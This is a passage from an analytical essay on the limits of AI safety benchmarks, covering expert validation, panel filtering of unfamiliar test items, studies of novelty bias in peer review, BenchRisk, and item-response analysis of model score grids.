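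Expert agreement with the grades is evidence mainly about recognition, and only for kinds of failure that appear in the labelled sample. In the VERA-MH study, for example, the share of high-harm cases that each judge model caught estimates $P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{recorded})$ for the harms in that benchmark's rubric. It provides no estimate for a harm that appeared in none of the study's conversations, and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Experts who write or review test items can also improve elicitation, but mostly for failures they have in mind. Recording depends largely on engineering decisions, which a panel of clinicians is unlikely to review.

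Repeating a benchmark mainly helps testers detect failures that occur at random in situations the benchmark already contains. If each of a hundred independent attempts had a 1% chance of detecting a failure, the chance of detecting it at least once would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. But repeated runs of a benchmark are usually far from independent. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 186 use predefined, fixed data. If none of the mailboxes in such a benchmark is nearly full, running it again will not add one that is.

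### Catching more than the builders listed

A benchmark can sometimes flag a failure that its builders never imagined, for example when its criteria describe outcomes. A rule that no message may disappear unless the user asked to delete it would catch the email assistant's failure whether the cause was a full mailbox, a software bug or a misread instruction. DistressBench's rule that an empty reply scores zero works the same way. Outcome criteria therefore cover failures of the second degree, which are new kinds of harm that existing criteria still catch.

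Checking outcomes improves recognition, but the failure still has to occur and leave a record. Even if the probability of recognition rose from 0.40 to 0.95, the chance of detecting the deletions would be only about 2.4%. The test also has to contain the outcome. A program can compare a mailbox before and after a test, but the user in a crisis conversation is invented and has no later outcome to check, so the criteria have to describe the chatbot's reply. A study that followed real users could in principle expose even a failure of the fourth degree, which experts would not recognise from the transcript, but it would require much more than a fixed set of test items.

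A more serious objection to the indistinguishability argument is that failures may share causes. Suppose that half of all chatbots have a general tendency to say what users want to hear, and that this tendency makes both flattery, which a benchmark tests, and some other harm that nobody has described more likely. Of the chatbots with the tendency, 80% fail the flattery test and 40% have the undescribed failure. Of the rest, 10% fail the test and 5% have the undescribed failure. Assume the two failures are otherwise unrelated. Before any testing, a given chatbot has a 22.5% chance of having the undescribed failure. That chance rises to about 36% if the chatbot fails the flattery test and falls to about 11% if it passes.

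A score can therefore be evidence about a failure outside the test. Two chatbots with the same score could still differ elsewhere, but a shared cause would make some differences unlikely. But the calculation requires the 40% and 5% figures, and nobody can estimate those for an undescribed failure. Testers would have to argue from general knowledge of how such systems work.

The evidence for shared causes is mixed. Yu and colleagues cite work in which some harmless-looking prompts drew harmful responses and clustered with prompts already known to be unsafe. This slightly supports the objection, because harms outside the list resembled those on it. But the same work found that prompts under a single label, "violent wrongdoing", split into groups with different functions, such as planning an operation and role-playing a story. Separate scales also predicted the HarmBench results better than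 a single scale did, which is further evidence against shared causes. If refusals of different listed requests are only loosely related, a link with an unlisted failure needs its own evidence. A developer might also train a model to stop flattering users on test-like items without removing the underlying tendency, and passing the test would then be much less reassuring.

When two failures share a cause, the first can be a warning sign of the second even if nobody recognises the second, so the warning can cover failures of any degree, including the fourth. But it only gives testers a reason to look harder, without indicating what to look for.

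Experts can also recognise problems that they could not have listed. Some testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o sensed a problem in this way, as discussed later. Experts can therefore recognise failures of the third degree on sight, even though these meet the criteria, but by definition they can't recognise failures of the fourth degree this way.

Detecting an undescribed failure also depends on experts reading the relevant responses and being free to report what they notice. AILuminate's raters don't have that freedom, and in many benchmarks experts read only a sample. If a new failure occurs in one response in 1,000 and experts read a random 500, they have about a 39% chance of seeing it. A box on the rating form for anything else that seems wrong would be easy to add and would let builders use knowledge that the criteria leave out. But the builders would then be relying on the experts' comments,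 and a high kappa would not be evidence that the experts had noticed every failure.

### Unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem, called contrastive underdetermination, in which evidence that supports one theory may support others equally well. Some have tried to show that every theory has a rival that makes exactly the same predictions, so that no evidence could ever separate them. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford thinks there are too few convincing examples to support such a sweeping claim. But he argues that the worry doesn't depend on such rivals, because a rival only has to fit the evidence scientists have at the time, and it may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

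His evidence is historical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (which is not named after him) explains, physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. At each stage, the evidence for the accepted theory also supported the theories that would replace it, but scientists had not yet conceived of them. Stanford argues that this has happened repeatedly in almost every field, so today's scientists are probably also missing serious alternatives to their theories. He accepts that current theories are better supported than any rivals scientists have produced.

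Ruhmkorff says such an alternative must be at least as well confirmed as the best existing theory, a serious scientific competitor to it, and so far unconceived. Requiring a serious competitor excludes possibilities such as Descartes's all-powerful demon, which would cast doubt on every belief equally.

For a benchmark, the corresponding claim is that the system has no serious failures, and the rival claim is that it has a serious failure of a kind nobody has described. A perfect score is consistent with both. The indistinguishability argument shows that the rival claim could be true. A history like Stanford's would give a reason to think it likely, and for AI that history would be a record of systems that passed the tests of their day and then failed in ways the testers had not conceived of.

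The analogy is imperfect, however, because Newton's theory replaced Descartes's, while a newly discovered failure adds to the known ones. A good test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users remains good after someone discovers an unrelated harm. Stanford's argument therefore counts against claims that a benchmark is complete, but mostly doesn't undermine its measurement of the harms it lists.

A common reply to underdetermination, associated with the philosopher Philip Kitcher, is that critics should produce a rival theory before asking anyone to give up the current one. Kitcher was addressing rivals with identical predictions, but people could say the same to someone who worries about unknown failures. The reply has some force here, because a worry that applies equally to every chatbot doesn't help a buyer choose between two of them. But physicists can usually keep using their best theory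 until a better one appears, whereas a developer who waits for somebody to name a failure may discover it when it harms users.

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) offers a more constructive reply. It uses a formal model of probability to examine when a failure to find alternatives to a theory counts in the theory's favour. If many capable scientists have looked for a rival and found none, the paper argues, we should lower our estimate of how many serious rivals exist, which makes the theory more likely to be right. By the same reasoning, if many skilled testers have looked for new failures in a system and found none, the system probably has fewer of them than we would otherwise expect.

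How much fewer depends on how good the search was. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before testing, that the system has a given failure, and let $d$ be the probability that the test would detect it. If the test finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability becomes

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

If $\pi$ starts at 50% for both failures of the email assistant, a clean result lowers the probability of threatening messages, where $d$ is 0.855, to about 13%. For unrequested deletions, where $d$ is 0.01, it lowers the probability only to 49.7%, so it is almost worthless as evidence about them. Experts who only check labels against a rubric aren't searching for new failures, so their agreement can't serve as the failed search this argument depends on.

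van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it can persuade only people who already accept that something other than observation can support a theory. The objection probably has less force for AI testing, since testers who search a system for failures are observing that system. Their main difficulty is estimating $d$ for failures that nobody has described.

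### What 210 benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks to see how often benchmark builders attempt such a search. They classified the risks each benchmark addresses by whether safety testers are aware of them and whether testers understand them, in the sense of having empirical knowledge or verified cases. The four combinations are known as the Rumsfeld matrix, after the former American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

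| Category | Aware? | Understood? | Example of a risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | toxic language, tested with established prompts | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | new ways around a model's safeguards | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | errors on data unlike the training data | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | harmful behaviour that emerges only when AI systems interact | 2 (1%) |

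A benchmark of known unknowns may generate thousands of new prompts, but mostly to find new examples of an expected harm. GPTFuzz, for instance, varies the wording of prompts to find ones that get past a model's safeguards. Most such discoveries would be of the first degree of novelty.

"Unknown knowns", the least intuitive of the names, are risks that are well documented in another field but that safety testers have overlooked. For example, machine-learning researchers have long known that systems perform worse on data unlike their training data, yet few safety benchmarks test for this. These risks are close to the third degree, because an expert from the right field would recognise them, and inviting that expert may be enough to fix the oversight.

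Only two benchmarks fell into the last category. For one, Perez and colleagues used language models to write test questions and found behaviour they had not anticipated, including flattering agreement with users. The other, LLMArena, puts several language models in a shared environment to test how they interact.

Yu and colleagues describe their counts as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements", because people classified the benchmarks by hand. Two of the team first compared their classifications of 10 benchmarks and settled the unclear cases. The whole team then divided up the full set, a second person checked each classification, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. Some judgements must still have been hard. For example, flattering agreement was unanticipated when Perez and colleagues found it, but a benchmark that tests for it today belongs among the known knowns.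 A few different decisions could easily change the counts of 2 and 5. The large majority held by the known knowns is much less sensitive to such changes. If the team had wrongly placed 40 of the 170 benchmarks in that category, the remaining 130 would still be 62% of the total.

The selection of papers is probably a bigger limitation. The team searched for papers containing the word "benchmark" and a safety-related term, so they would have missed many open-ended searches for failures that were described in other terms. The survey is good evidence that benchmark builders rarely look for unanticipated failures, but much weaker evidence about how often anyone does.

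Builders could at least state which risks they knowingly left out. Yu and colleagues recommend a section on this in every benchmark paper, but found that only 72 of the 210 were explicit about such limits. Such a section would stop some readers from treating a score as a measure of overall safety, but it could list only the gaps the builders knew about.

### Checking a benchmark against a list

The same limit applies when people check the benchmarks themselves against a list of known problems. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor and colleagues present BenchRisk, which scores how far people can rely on a benchmark when making decisions. It lists 57 failure modes (ways a benchmark could mislead its users) and 196 measures that reduce their likelihood or severity.

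Experts estimate the severity of each failure mode on a scale from 0 to 1. The likelihood of each failure mode starts at 1, the worst case, and falls if the benchmark's builders have taken a relevant precaution. In one failure mode, developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust their system until it does well. BenchRisk gives this a severity of 0.8. Restricting access to the test lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. AILuminate earned these points, while WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, did not. The team adds up the points and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 100 means that the builders have dealt with all *known* risk.

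Two benchmarks with the same precautions get the same BenchRisk score, even if one has a serious flaw that isn't on the list. Perfect agreement among reviewers would still show only that they applied the list consistently. When five members of the team separately applied it to BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, they agreed unanimously on 117 of the 196 precautions. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.53, which the team describes as moderate.

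The list's history also influences the scores. The list began with problems that the builders of AILuminate's predecessor had found in their own work, and it grew while they built AILuminate. Of the 26 benchmarks scored, AILuminate has the highest average, 74, and the runner-up has 61. McGregor and colleagues, who include at least one of AILuminate's builders, acknowledge that starting with particular benchmarks may bias the results. They expect it to favour the early benchmarks in some ways, since the list covers more of their precautions, and to penalise them in others, since the team had more time to find flaws specific to them. AILuminate may well deserve its place, because its builders took precautions that most academic benchmarks lack, but the score doesn't show how much of its lead comes from good design and how much from a good fit with the list.

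The list's growth is also a rough test of whether a list can seem complete when it isn't. After the team had worked through five benchmarks and a paper on benchmark quality, the next three benchmarks added far fewer entries, and the team felt confident enough to process many more in parallel. But when they tried some benchmarks that use simulators during the test, they found so many new candidate failure modes that they left them for future work. The earlier slowdown had shown only that the list covered benchmarks like the first few. A benchmark such as VERA-MH, in which a language model simulates the user, may well have flaws of the kind the team set aside.

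Yu and colleagues used a similar stopping rule for the themes in their survey. After they had reviewed 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 added no substantively new patterns, and they continued to 210 to confirm this. That is reasonable evidence that they had found the common patterns among benchmarks that match their search terms. As with BenchRisk, a different kind of test could still add new patterns.

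People did find one unlisted flaw by examining one benchmark's history. ARC-AGI, which tests how efficiently an AI system learns new skills, has a private version that its organisers used in repeated competitions. BenchRisk's list warned against unlimited attempts, and the competitions limited them. But entrants still made about 10,000 attempts over four years, and the organisers came to suspect that the entries had become fitted to the test. McGregor and colleagues added this as a new candidate failure mode. If the organisers were right, it was a failure of the third degree for BenchRisk, because the existing warning did not catch it but experts still recognised it.

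BenchRisk's list of problems includes a catch-all entry for when a benchmark's builders "failed to account for an idiosyncratic failure mode". The main precaution is peer review, which the team compares to red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). This is sensible because outside reviewers may notice something the builders missed. But BenchRisk records whether a precaution is present, so a benchmark can earn the same credit for a cursory review as for a thorough one.

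## Does validation favour what experts already accept?

Reviewers and expert panels can also remove test items from a benchmark. For example, a builder might propose an item about a chatbot that slowly draws users away from their friends. If most of the panel have never come across that harm, they may vote the item down, leaving nothing in the benchmark that could elicit the failure.

Conservative bias here means a tendency to reject unfamiliar items or findings more often than their quality warrants. Engineers use "conservative" differently, to describe designs with a safety margin, such as a bridge built to carry several times its expected load. AILuminate's judge model is conservative in the engineers' sense, because its builders tuned it to flag doubtful responses. The two kinds of conservatism can conflict. A panel that wanted a safety margin would often keep a doubtful item, since an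 unnecessary test usually does less harm than a missed danger.

### How a filter removes unfamiliar items

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. A builder has 100 candidate items, of which 80 concern familiar harms and 20 concern unfamiliar ones. Ten experts vote on each item. Each expert endorses a familiar item with probability 0.95 and an unfamiliar one with probability 0.6, and the builder keeps items that at least nine experts endorse. An item that each expert endorses with probability $p$ survives with probability

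$$p^{10} + 10\,p^9(1-p)$$

This is about 0.914 for a familiar item and 0.046 for an unfamiliar one. The final benchmark has about 73 familiar items and 1 unfamiliar item, so the unfamiliar share falls from 20% to about 1.3%, even though most experts would endorse a typical unfamiliar item. The result depends heavily on where the builder sets the bar:

| Endorsements needed | Familiar items kept (of 80) | Unfamiliar items kept (of 20) | Unfamiliar share |
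|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 80.0 | 12.7 | 13.7% |
| 8 of 10 | 79.1 | 3.3 | 4.1% |
| 9 of 10 | 73.1 | 0.9 | 1.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 0.3% |

Filtering also makes the panel appear to agree more. Two experts picked at random give the same verdict on 83% of the items before filtering, and on 93% of the items that survive a nine-of-ten rule. Kappa would instead fall from about 0.19 to roughly zero, because hardly any rejections are left for the experts to agree on. So a builder who reports the raw percentage for the final items is giving a figure that the filter raised.

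The calculation assumes that the experts vote independently. Real experts share training and read the same journals, which makes the effect weaker. If all ten always voted the same way, they would endorse 12 of the 20 unfamiliar items and 76 of the 80 familiar ones, and the unfamiliar share would fall only to about 14%. Real panels are somewhere in between, so 1.3% is towards the severe end of the range. This also means that a strict rule works badly with a varied panel. Recruiting people from different backgrounds makes it more likely that somebody knows about an obscure harm, but under a nine-of-ten rule any two of the others can block the item that tests for it.

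The example shows a bias only if the unfamiliar items are as good as the familiar ones. If the experts were right to vote against them, the filter correctly removed weaker items.

### Lawshe's ratio

Nine out of ten may seem an arbitrary bar, but it follows from a common method for checking content validity. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 that experts rate each item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If $n$ of the $N$ experts choose "essential", the content validity ratio is

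$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The content validity ratio runs from -1, when no expert calls the item essential, to 1, when every expert does. With ten experts, eight votes give 0.60 and nine give 0.80. Scribbr's *What Is Content Validity?* reproduces the widely copied table of cut-offs, which sets 0.62 for ten experts, so an item with eight votes narrowly fails.

Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, confirmed the rule with exact probabilities. If each of ten experts decided by tossing a coin, nine or more would call an item essential 1.1% of the time, well below the conventional limit of 5%. Eight or more would do so 5.5% of the time, just above the limit. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, had calculated that eight was enough, but Ayre and Scally showed that they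 had misread the output of a spreadsheet function. In the filtering example, requiring nine votes rather than eight leaves one unfamiliar item instead of about three.

The cut-off therefore tests whether a panel's support for an item could be due to chance, not whether the item is good. If eight experts out of ten support an item, the rule discards it, even though they may be right. The wording of the scale probably makes items about unfamiliar harms even more likely to be rejected, because a vote of "useful, but not essential" counts against an item. An expert who has never seen a chatbot isolate its users might find an item about that harm useful but hesitate to call it essential.

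Larger panels reject fewer unfamiliar items, because chance agreement is less likely with more experts, so the required proportion of votes is lower. With 40 experts, Lawshe's rule requires 26 votes, or 65%. On the same assumptions, about 6 of the 20 unfamiliar items would pass, and nearly all the familiar ones.

Wilson and colleagues list uses of the ratio in nursing, education, market research and hiring. A benchmark builder who drops contested items applies the same kind of rule without calculating the ratio, and may not know how strict the rule is.

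### Discussion, convergence and majority labels

Panels can also overlook an unfamiliar concern without ever voting on it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student body president. In some groups, each member saw only part of the information that favoured the strongest candidate. Together, the members knew enough to identify that candidate, but most of these groups chose someone else. They tended to discuss what everybody knew and what supported their initial preferences.

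A panel is more likely to raise widely known concerns partly because more of its members can mention them. Suppose each of ten panellists independently has a 20% chance of mentioning each concern they know about. If all ten know about a concern, the chance that somebody mentions it is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If only one knows about it, the chance is 20%. The discussion can therefore be mostly about old ideas even if nobody on the panel is hostile to new ones. The organisers can reduce the problem by asking each expert privately, before any discussion, for a concern that the others may not have thought of.

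Delphi panels, the best-known form of structured elicitation, keep answers anonymous but still put pressure on experts to converge. Organisers typically show each expert the group's middle answer and ask those far from it to revise or explain their own. An expert who is alone in thinking that an item matters has to write a justification in every round, whereas moving towards the middle requires no explanation. Experts who feel ignored may also drop out, which increases agreement without changing anyone's mind. If the spread of answers narrows over three rounds, the experts could have learned from each other or the dissenters could have got tired, and the final figures would look the same in both cases.

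Judge models trained on majority labels can leave minority concerns out of every later grade. Suppose 40% of qualified raters would object to a certain kind of reply. If three raters label each example and the majority decides, the label will be "unsafe" only about 35% of the time. A judge model tuned to give the most likely label will then learn to pass every such reply, and it may still agree very well with the majority labels overall. Builders can avoid this by training the judge to predict what share of raters would object.

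Comparing a new benchmark with existing ones can also favour what experts already accept, because a test of something new may correlate only weakly with the old ones and so look invalid.

### What studies of peer review found

These mechanisms could bias a panel, but they don't show whether panels usually are biased. The best evidence comes from studies comparing how scientific reviewers treat novel and conventional work.

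Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within an American medical school's grant competition, which attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in a database of about 21 million articles.

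Scores fell by 2.67 points from the least to the most novel proposal, after adjusting for the applicant's record, the topic and the format of the proposal. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this drop. Among the least novel proposals, scores rose with small increases in novelty. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts misjudge very novel ideas because they interpret them using knowledge developed for other problems.

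The 2.67 figure is uncertain. The team could randomise who reviewed a proposal but not how novel it was, and they accept that novel proposals may have been worse on average. The estimate uses 689 scores, but these cover only 72 proposals, all from applicants within the university. Since novelty varies only between proposals, 72 is the more relevant sample size. Without adjustments, the drop was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team takes this as a sign that the adjustments were needed. It also means that the penalty appears only when comparing proposals that are otherwise similar, so the result depends on having chosen the right adjustments.

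In a firmer result from the same experiment, reviewers who had published on hormone-related disease gave scores 0.37 points lower on average than those who had not. Because the assignment was random, the reviewers' expertise probably caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws. If the same is true of benchmarks, a panel of suicide specialists may give lower scores to suicide items than general doctors would, whether or not the items are new.

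People often cite *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) as evidence that experts reject the best work. The study followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. The 14 most-cited manuscripts had all been rejected, 12 of them by editors who did not send them to reviewers.

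Rejected manuscripts made up about 92% of those eventually published, so even if citations had nothing to do with the journals' decisions, the 14 most cited papers would all have been rejected by the journals about a third of the time. The result shows that the journals were poor at spotting the most influential papers, but it is no evidence that they were prejudiced against them. Siler and colleagues found that the editors and reviewers made good decisions on the whole. Citations are a poor measure of unconventionality anyway, since some of the most cited papers in science describe routine methods. Fiona Godlee, who then edited one of the three journals, pointed out that editors also reject good papers that don't suit their readers.

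Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger sample. They examined 20,538 manuscripts submitted to two biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6), and the average rate was 32%.

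Reviewers in this study were mostly indifferent to novelty, but editors favoured it. Among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 percentage points more often, and at *Cell* the gap was 18.1 points. Being conventional helped even more, as manuscripts whose references were mostly standard combinations had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional ones. Manuscripts that scored highly on both measures, by including a few unusual combinations in an otherwise ordinary reference list, generally did best.

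The study's main weakness is missing data. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published versions, so they excluded rejected manuscripts that they couldn't match to a later publication. This removed about half of *Cell*'s rejected manuscripts, and the physics sample is only 15% of the original submissions. If the most novel rejected manuscripts were also the least likely to be published anywhere, journals would look more welcoming to novelty than they are. Novelty still predicted acceptance in a subset of *Cell* submissions for which the team had the original files. This supports the result for *Cell*, but its editors were unusually keen on novelty, so the check may not apply to other journals.

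Other work suggests that novel papers face disadvantages even when they are accepted. Liang, Mao and Li analysed about 700,000 publications and found that journals took longer to process novel ones, according to Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022). Social Science Space reports that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found highly novel papers in journals with an impact factor (a measure of average citations) 18% lower than the journals that published comparable papers. That study looked only at published papers, so it can't separate rejection by better-known journals from researchers' choices about where to submit.

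### From journals to benchmark panels

The studies may disagree partly because they look at different stages of research. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which reviewers are unbiased and like to be surprised, but still reject novel grant proposals and accept novel papers. Reviewers by definition think a surprising idea is probably wrong. Results in a paper can change their minds, but a proposal has no results to show. In *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2022), Teplitskiy likewise says that novel ideas may still fare worse at earlier stages.

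A benchmark panel could resemble either a grant panel or a group of journal reviewers, depending on what evidence the builder provides. If a builder proposes an item about a chatbot that isolates its users, with no evidence that any chatbot does so, the experts are like a grant panel, but if the builder brings transcripts of a chatbot doing it, they are closer to journal reviewers. The evidence therefore gives most reason to worry that experts will reject items about harms that somebody has imagined but nobody has yet observed, and much less reason to worry about harms that have been demonstrated.

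Unfamiliar items could fare better or worse in benchmark validation than novel work does in science. Only 12 of the 150 proposals in the grant competition could win, so a slightly lower score could mean rejection, whereas a benchmark usually has room for another item. But journals look for surprising results, and a benchmark panel may have nobody like *Cell*'s editors to argue for surprising items. Experts who check items against a list of harms may be especially likely to see an unfamiliar item as a mistake.

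All of these studies observed scientists judging science, and none observed a panel choosing benchmark items, so we can only infer by analogy that benchmark panels share the bias. A direct study would need items of known quality. For instance, researchers could use minutes or ratings from panels that met several years ago to compare how they treated items about harms that were well known at the time with items about harms that were not, where incidents have since confirmed both. They would also need unfamiliar items that turned out to be mistaken, because a panel that rejected these as often as the unfamiliar items that proved correct was just rejecting whatever it didn't recognise.

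### The case for strict panels

Many unfamiliar benchmark items are mistakes. A builder may misread an odd reply as dangerous, or describe a harm so vaguely that graders could not apply the item consistently. Experts who reject such items are using the knowledge the builder recruited them for.

Studies of rejected manuscripts suggest that reviewers are usually right about ordinary cases. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares papers that one journal had rejected with other papers in the journal that later published them. This removes the advantage of appearing in a famous journal. At 93% of journals, the rejected papers received fewer citations than the median paper alongside them, and on average they received 40.3% as many. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found a similar pattern at one journal on social simulation. The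 journal's own articles averaged 34.4 citations, while manuscripts it rejected that later appeared in other journals averaged 13.7.

Neither comparison shows that reviewers treat novel work fairly, since most rejected manuscripts are probably weak for ordinary reasons. Citations may also undervalue the exceptions. NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a summary of a study by Wang and colleagues, warns that short-term citation counts can miss the value of novel research, which people often recognise late.

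Keeping bad items also does harm. If 16 of the 20 unfamiliar items in the example were mistaken and the builder kept them all, 16% of the benchmark would measure something other than safety, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. Developers would spend time fixing harmless behaviour. After several false alarms, they might stop investigating the results, including those that show real failures.

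How strict a panel should be depends on the relative size of these costs. If $B$ is the cost of missing a real failure and $C$ is the cost of a false alarm, an item is worth keeping when its probability of being sound exceeds

$$\frac{C}{B + C}$$

If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so a batch with only 4 sound items out of 20 is still worth keeping. But false alarms do more harm as they accumulate, because each one makes people less willing to investigate the next. A wrong item also does more harm in a published score than in a private test, since it may lead buyers to reject a good product. This is a good reason to use different rules for published scores and private tests.

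### Keeping unfamiliar items in play

One way to do so is to keep contested items in a separate set. In the filtering example, the builder could score the items with nine or ten endorsements as usual and put those with four to eight in a second set, whose results don't count towards the published score. The second set would contain about 25 items, 18 of them unfamiliar, and the panel would discard only about one unfamiliar item altogether.

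This works well in the example because unfamiliar items split the panel, but evidence from science casts some doubt on whether they would. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for conventional ones, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no extra disagreement over novel manuscripts. If experts tend to agree in disliking unfamiliar items, those items will look like ordinary bad ones. If each expert had a 20% chance of endorsing an unfamiliar item, only about 12% of such items would reach the second set. A builder who wants to catch the rest needs to identify unfamiliar items directly, for example by measuring how little they resemble the items in existing benchmarks. Boudreau and colleagues similarly suggest showing grant reviewers a statistic on how novel each proposal is, and they argue that averaging more reviewers' scores won't help.

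Recording dissent takes less work. The builder keeps every rejected item, along with each expert's vote and reason. An expert might reject an item because "I've never seen a chatbot do this" or because "the wording is ambiguous", but only the first is a reason to look at the item again after an incident. These records help only if somebody reads them, though, and most of the developers Li and colleagues interviewed never went back to a published benchmark.

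Requiring less expert agreement for exploratory tests does more to find failures, because it lets builders run unfamiliar items on actual systems. How well this works depends on whether experts can tell sound items from mistaken ones. Suppose a builder has 20 sound unfamiliar items and 80 mistaken ones, and keeps those endorsed by at least six of ten experts. If each expert endorses sound items with probability 0.6 and mistaken ones with probability 0.3, the builder keeps about 13 sound items and 4 mistaken ones, which is an excellent result for an exploratory test. If the experts can't tell them apart and endorse both with probability 0.6, the builder keeps about 13 sound items and 51 mistaken ones, and someone has to read many transcripts to separate them.

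Running the items can provide the missing evidence. If an exploratory test produces a transcript in which a chatbot discourages a lonely user from calling a friend, the builder can take that transcript back to the panel. The experts would then be judging something a chatbot has done, and the comparison between grants and journals suggests they would be more willing to accept it.

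## Can patterns in the scores reveal something unnamed?

Running test items on many language models also produces evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the items. The results form a grid, with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a pass or fail in each cell. If a benchmark measures a single property, the grid should have a predictable structure, which a statistician can check for without knowing what the items are about. If the grid lacks that structure, the scores may partly reflect a tendency the builders never listed.

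The simplest check compares how whole benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and -1 means the reverse order. These correlations provide both convergent and discriminant evidence. For example, two refusal tests should rank models more alike than a refusal test and an arithmetic test do.

### Hidden traits and item difficulty

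Item response theory, a method from educational testing, works with single items instead of totals. It separates how able a pupil is from how hard a question is. On a refusal benchmark, passing an item means refusing the request, and a common version of the theory gives the probability that a language model passes item $j$ as

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's hidden tendency to refuse. The difficulty $b_j$ is the value of $\theta$ at which a model has a 50% chance of passing the item, and the discrimination $a_j$ controls how steeply that chance rises with $\theta$ around that point. Suppose a blatant request has a difficulty of -2, a disguised one has a difficulty of 1, and both have a discrimination of 1. A model with $\theta = 0$ then refuses the blatant request 88% of the time and the disguised one 27% of the time. Software estimates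 the traits and the item properties together from the grid. A simpler version gives every item the same discrimination, and a fuller one adds a minimum chance of passing each item.

*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula. The chance of passing must not fall as the trait rises, there must be only one trait, and the responses must be locally independent. Local independence means that once we know a model's trait value, its response to one item doesn't help us predict its response to another.

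A violation of local independence can reveal a second trait. Suppose 100 chatbots face 20 direct requests and 20 requests wrapped in a story. A quarter of the chatbots refuse everything, a quarter nothing, a quarter only the direct requests, and a quarter only the stories. The last two groups have the same total, so the simplest one-trait model gives them the same $\theta$ and predicts an even chance of refusal for each request. But anyone who saw one of these chatbots refuse a direct request could predict its other 39 responses perfectly. A statistician could find this pattern in the grid without reading any of the requests, though the grid wouldn't show that the stories made the difference.

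### Tests that share a label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 language models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four more on which the format of models' answers made their rankings disagree with those of HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. On one of these four, the team told models to answer in one word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two words, and 47 models failed all 52.

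The team grouped the remaining 48 benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. Scores on capability tests with the same label mostly agreed, but scores on safety tests often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Two benchmarks meant to measure bias can therefore rank models in unrelated orders, and a buyer's choice of product might depend on which one they looked at.

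Weak agreement doesn't prove that any of these tests is bad. Desai and colleagues compare some safety concepts to the Apgar score for newborns, which is useful even though the five signs it adds up need not rise and fall together. Labels such as "bias" are also broad, so two tests could measure different things that both deserve the name.

BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, has items that describe two people and ask a question the text doesn't answer, such as which of two gym-goers is strong. A model that picks the man may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly about missing information. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). It was also the only bias benchmark the team found in the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. An expert panel could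 easily approve every BBQ item as relevant to bias without noticing how much the score depends on reasoning.

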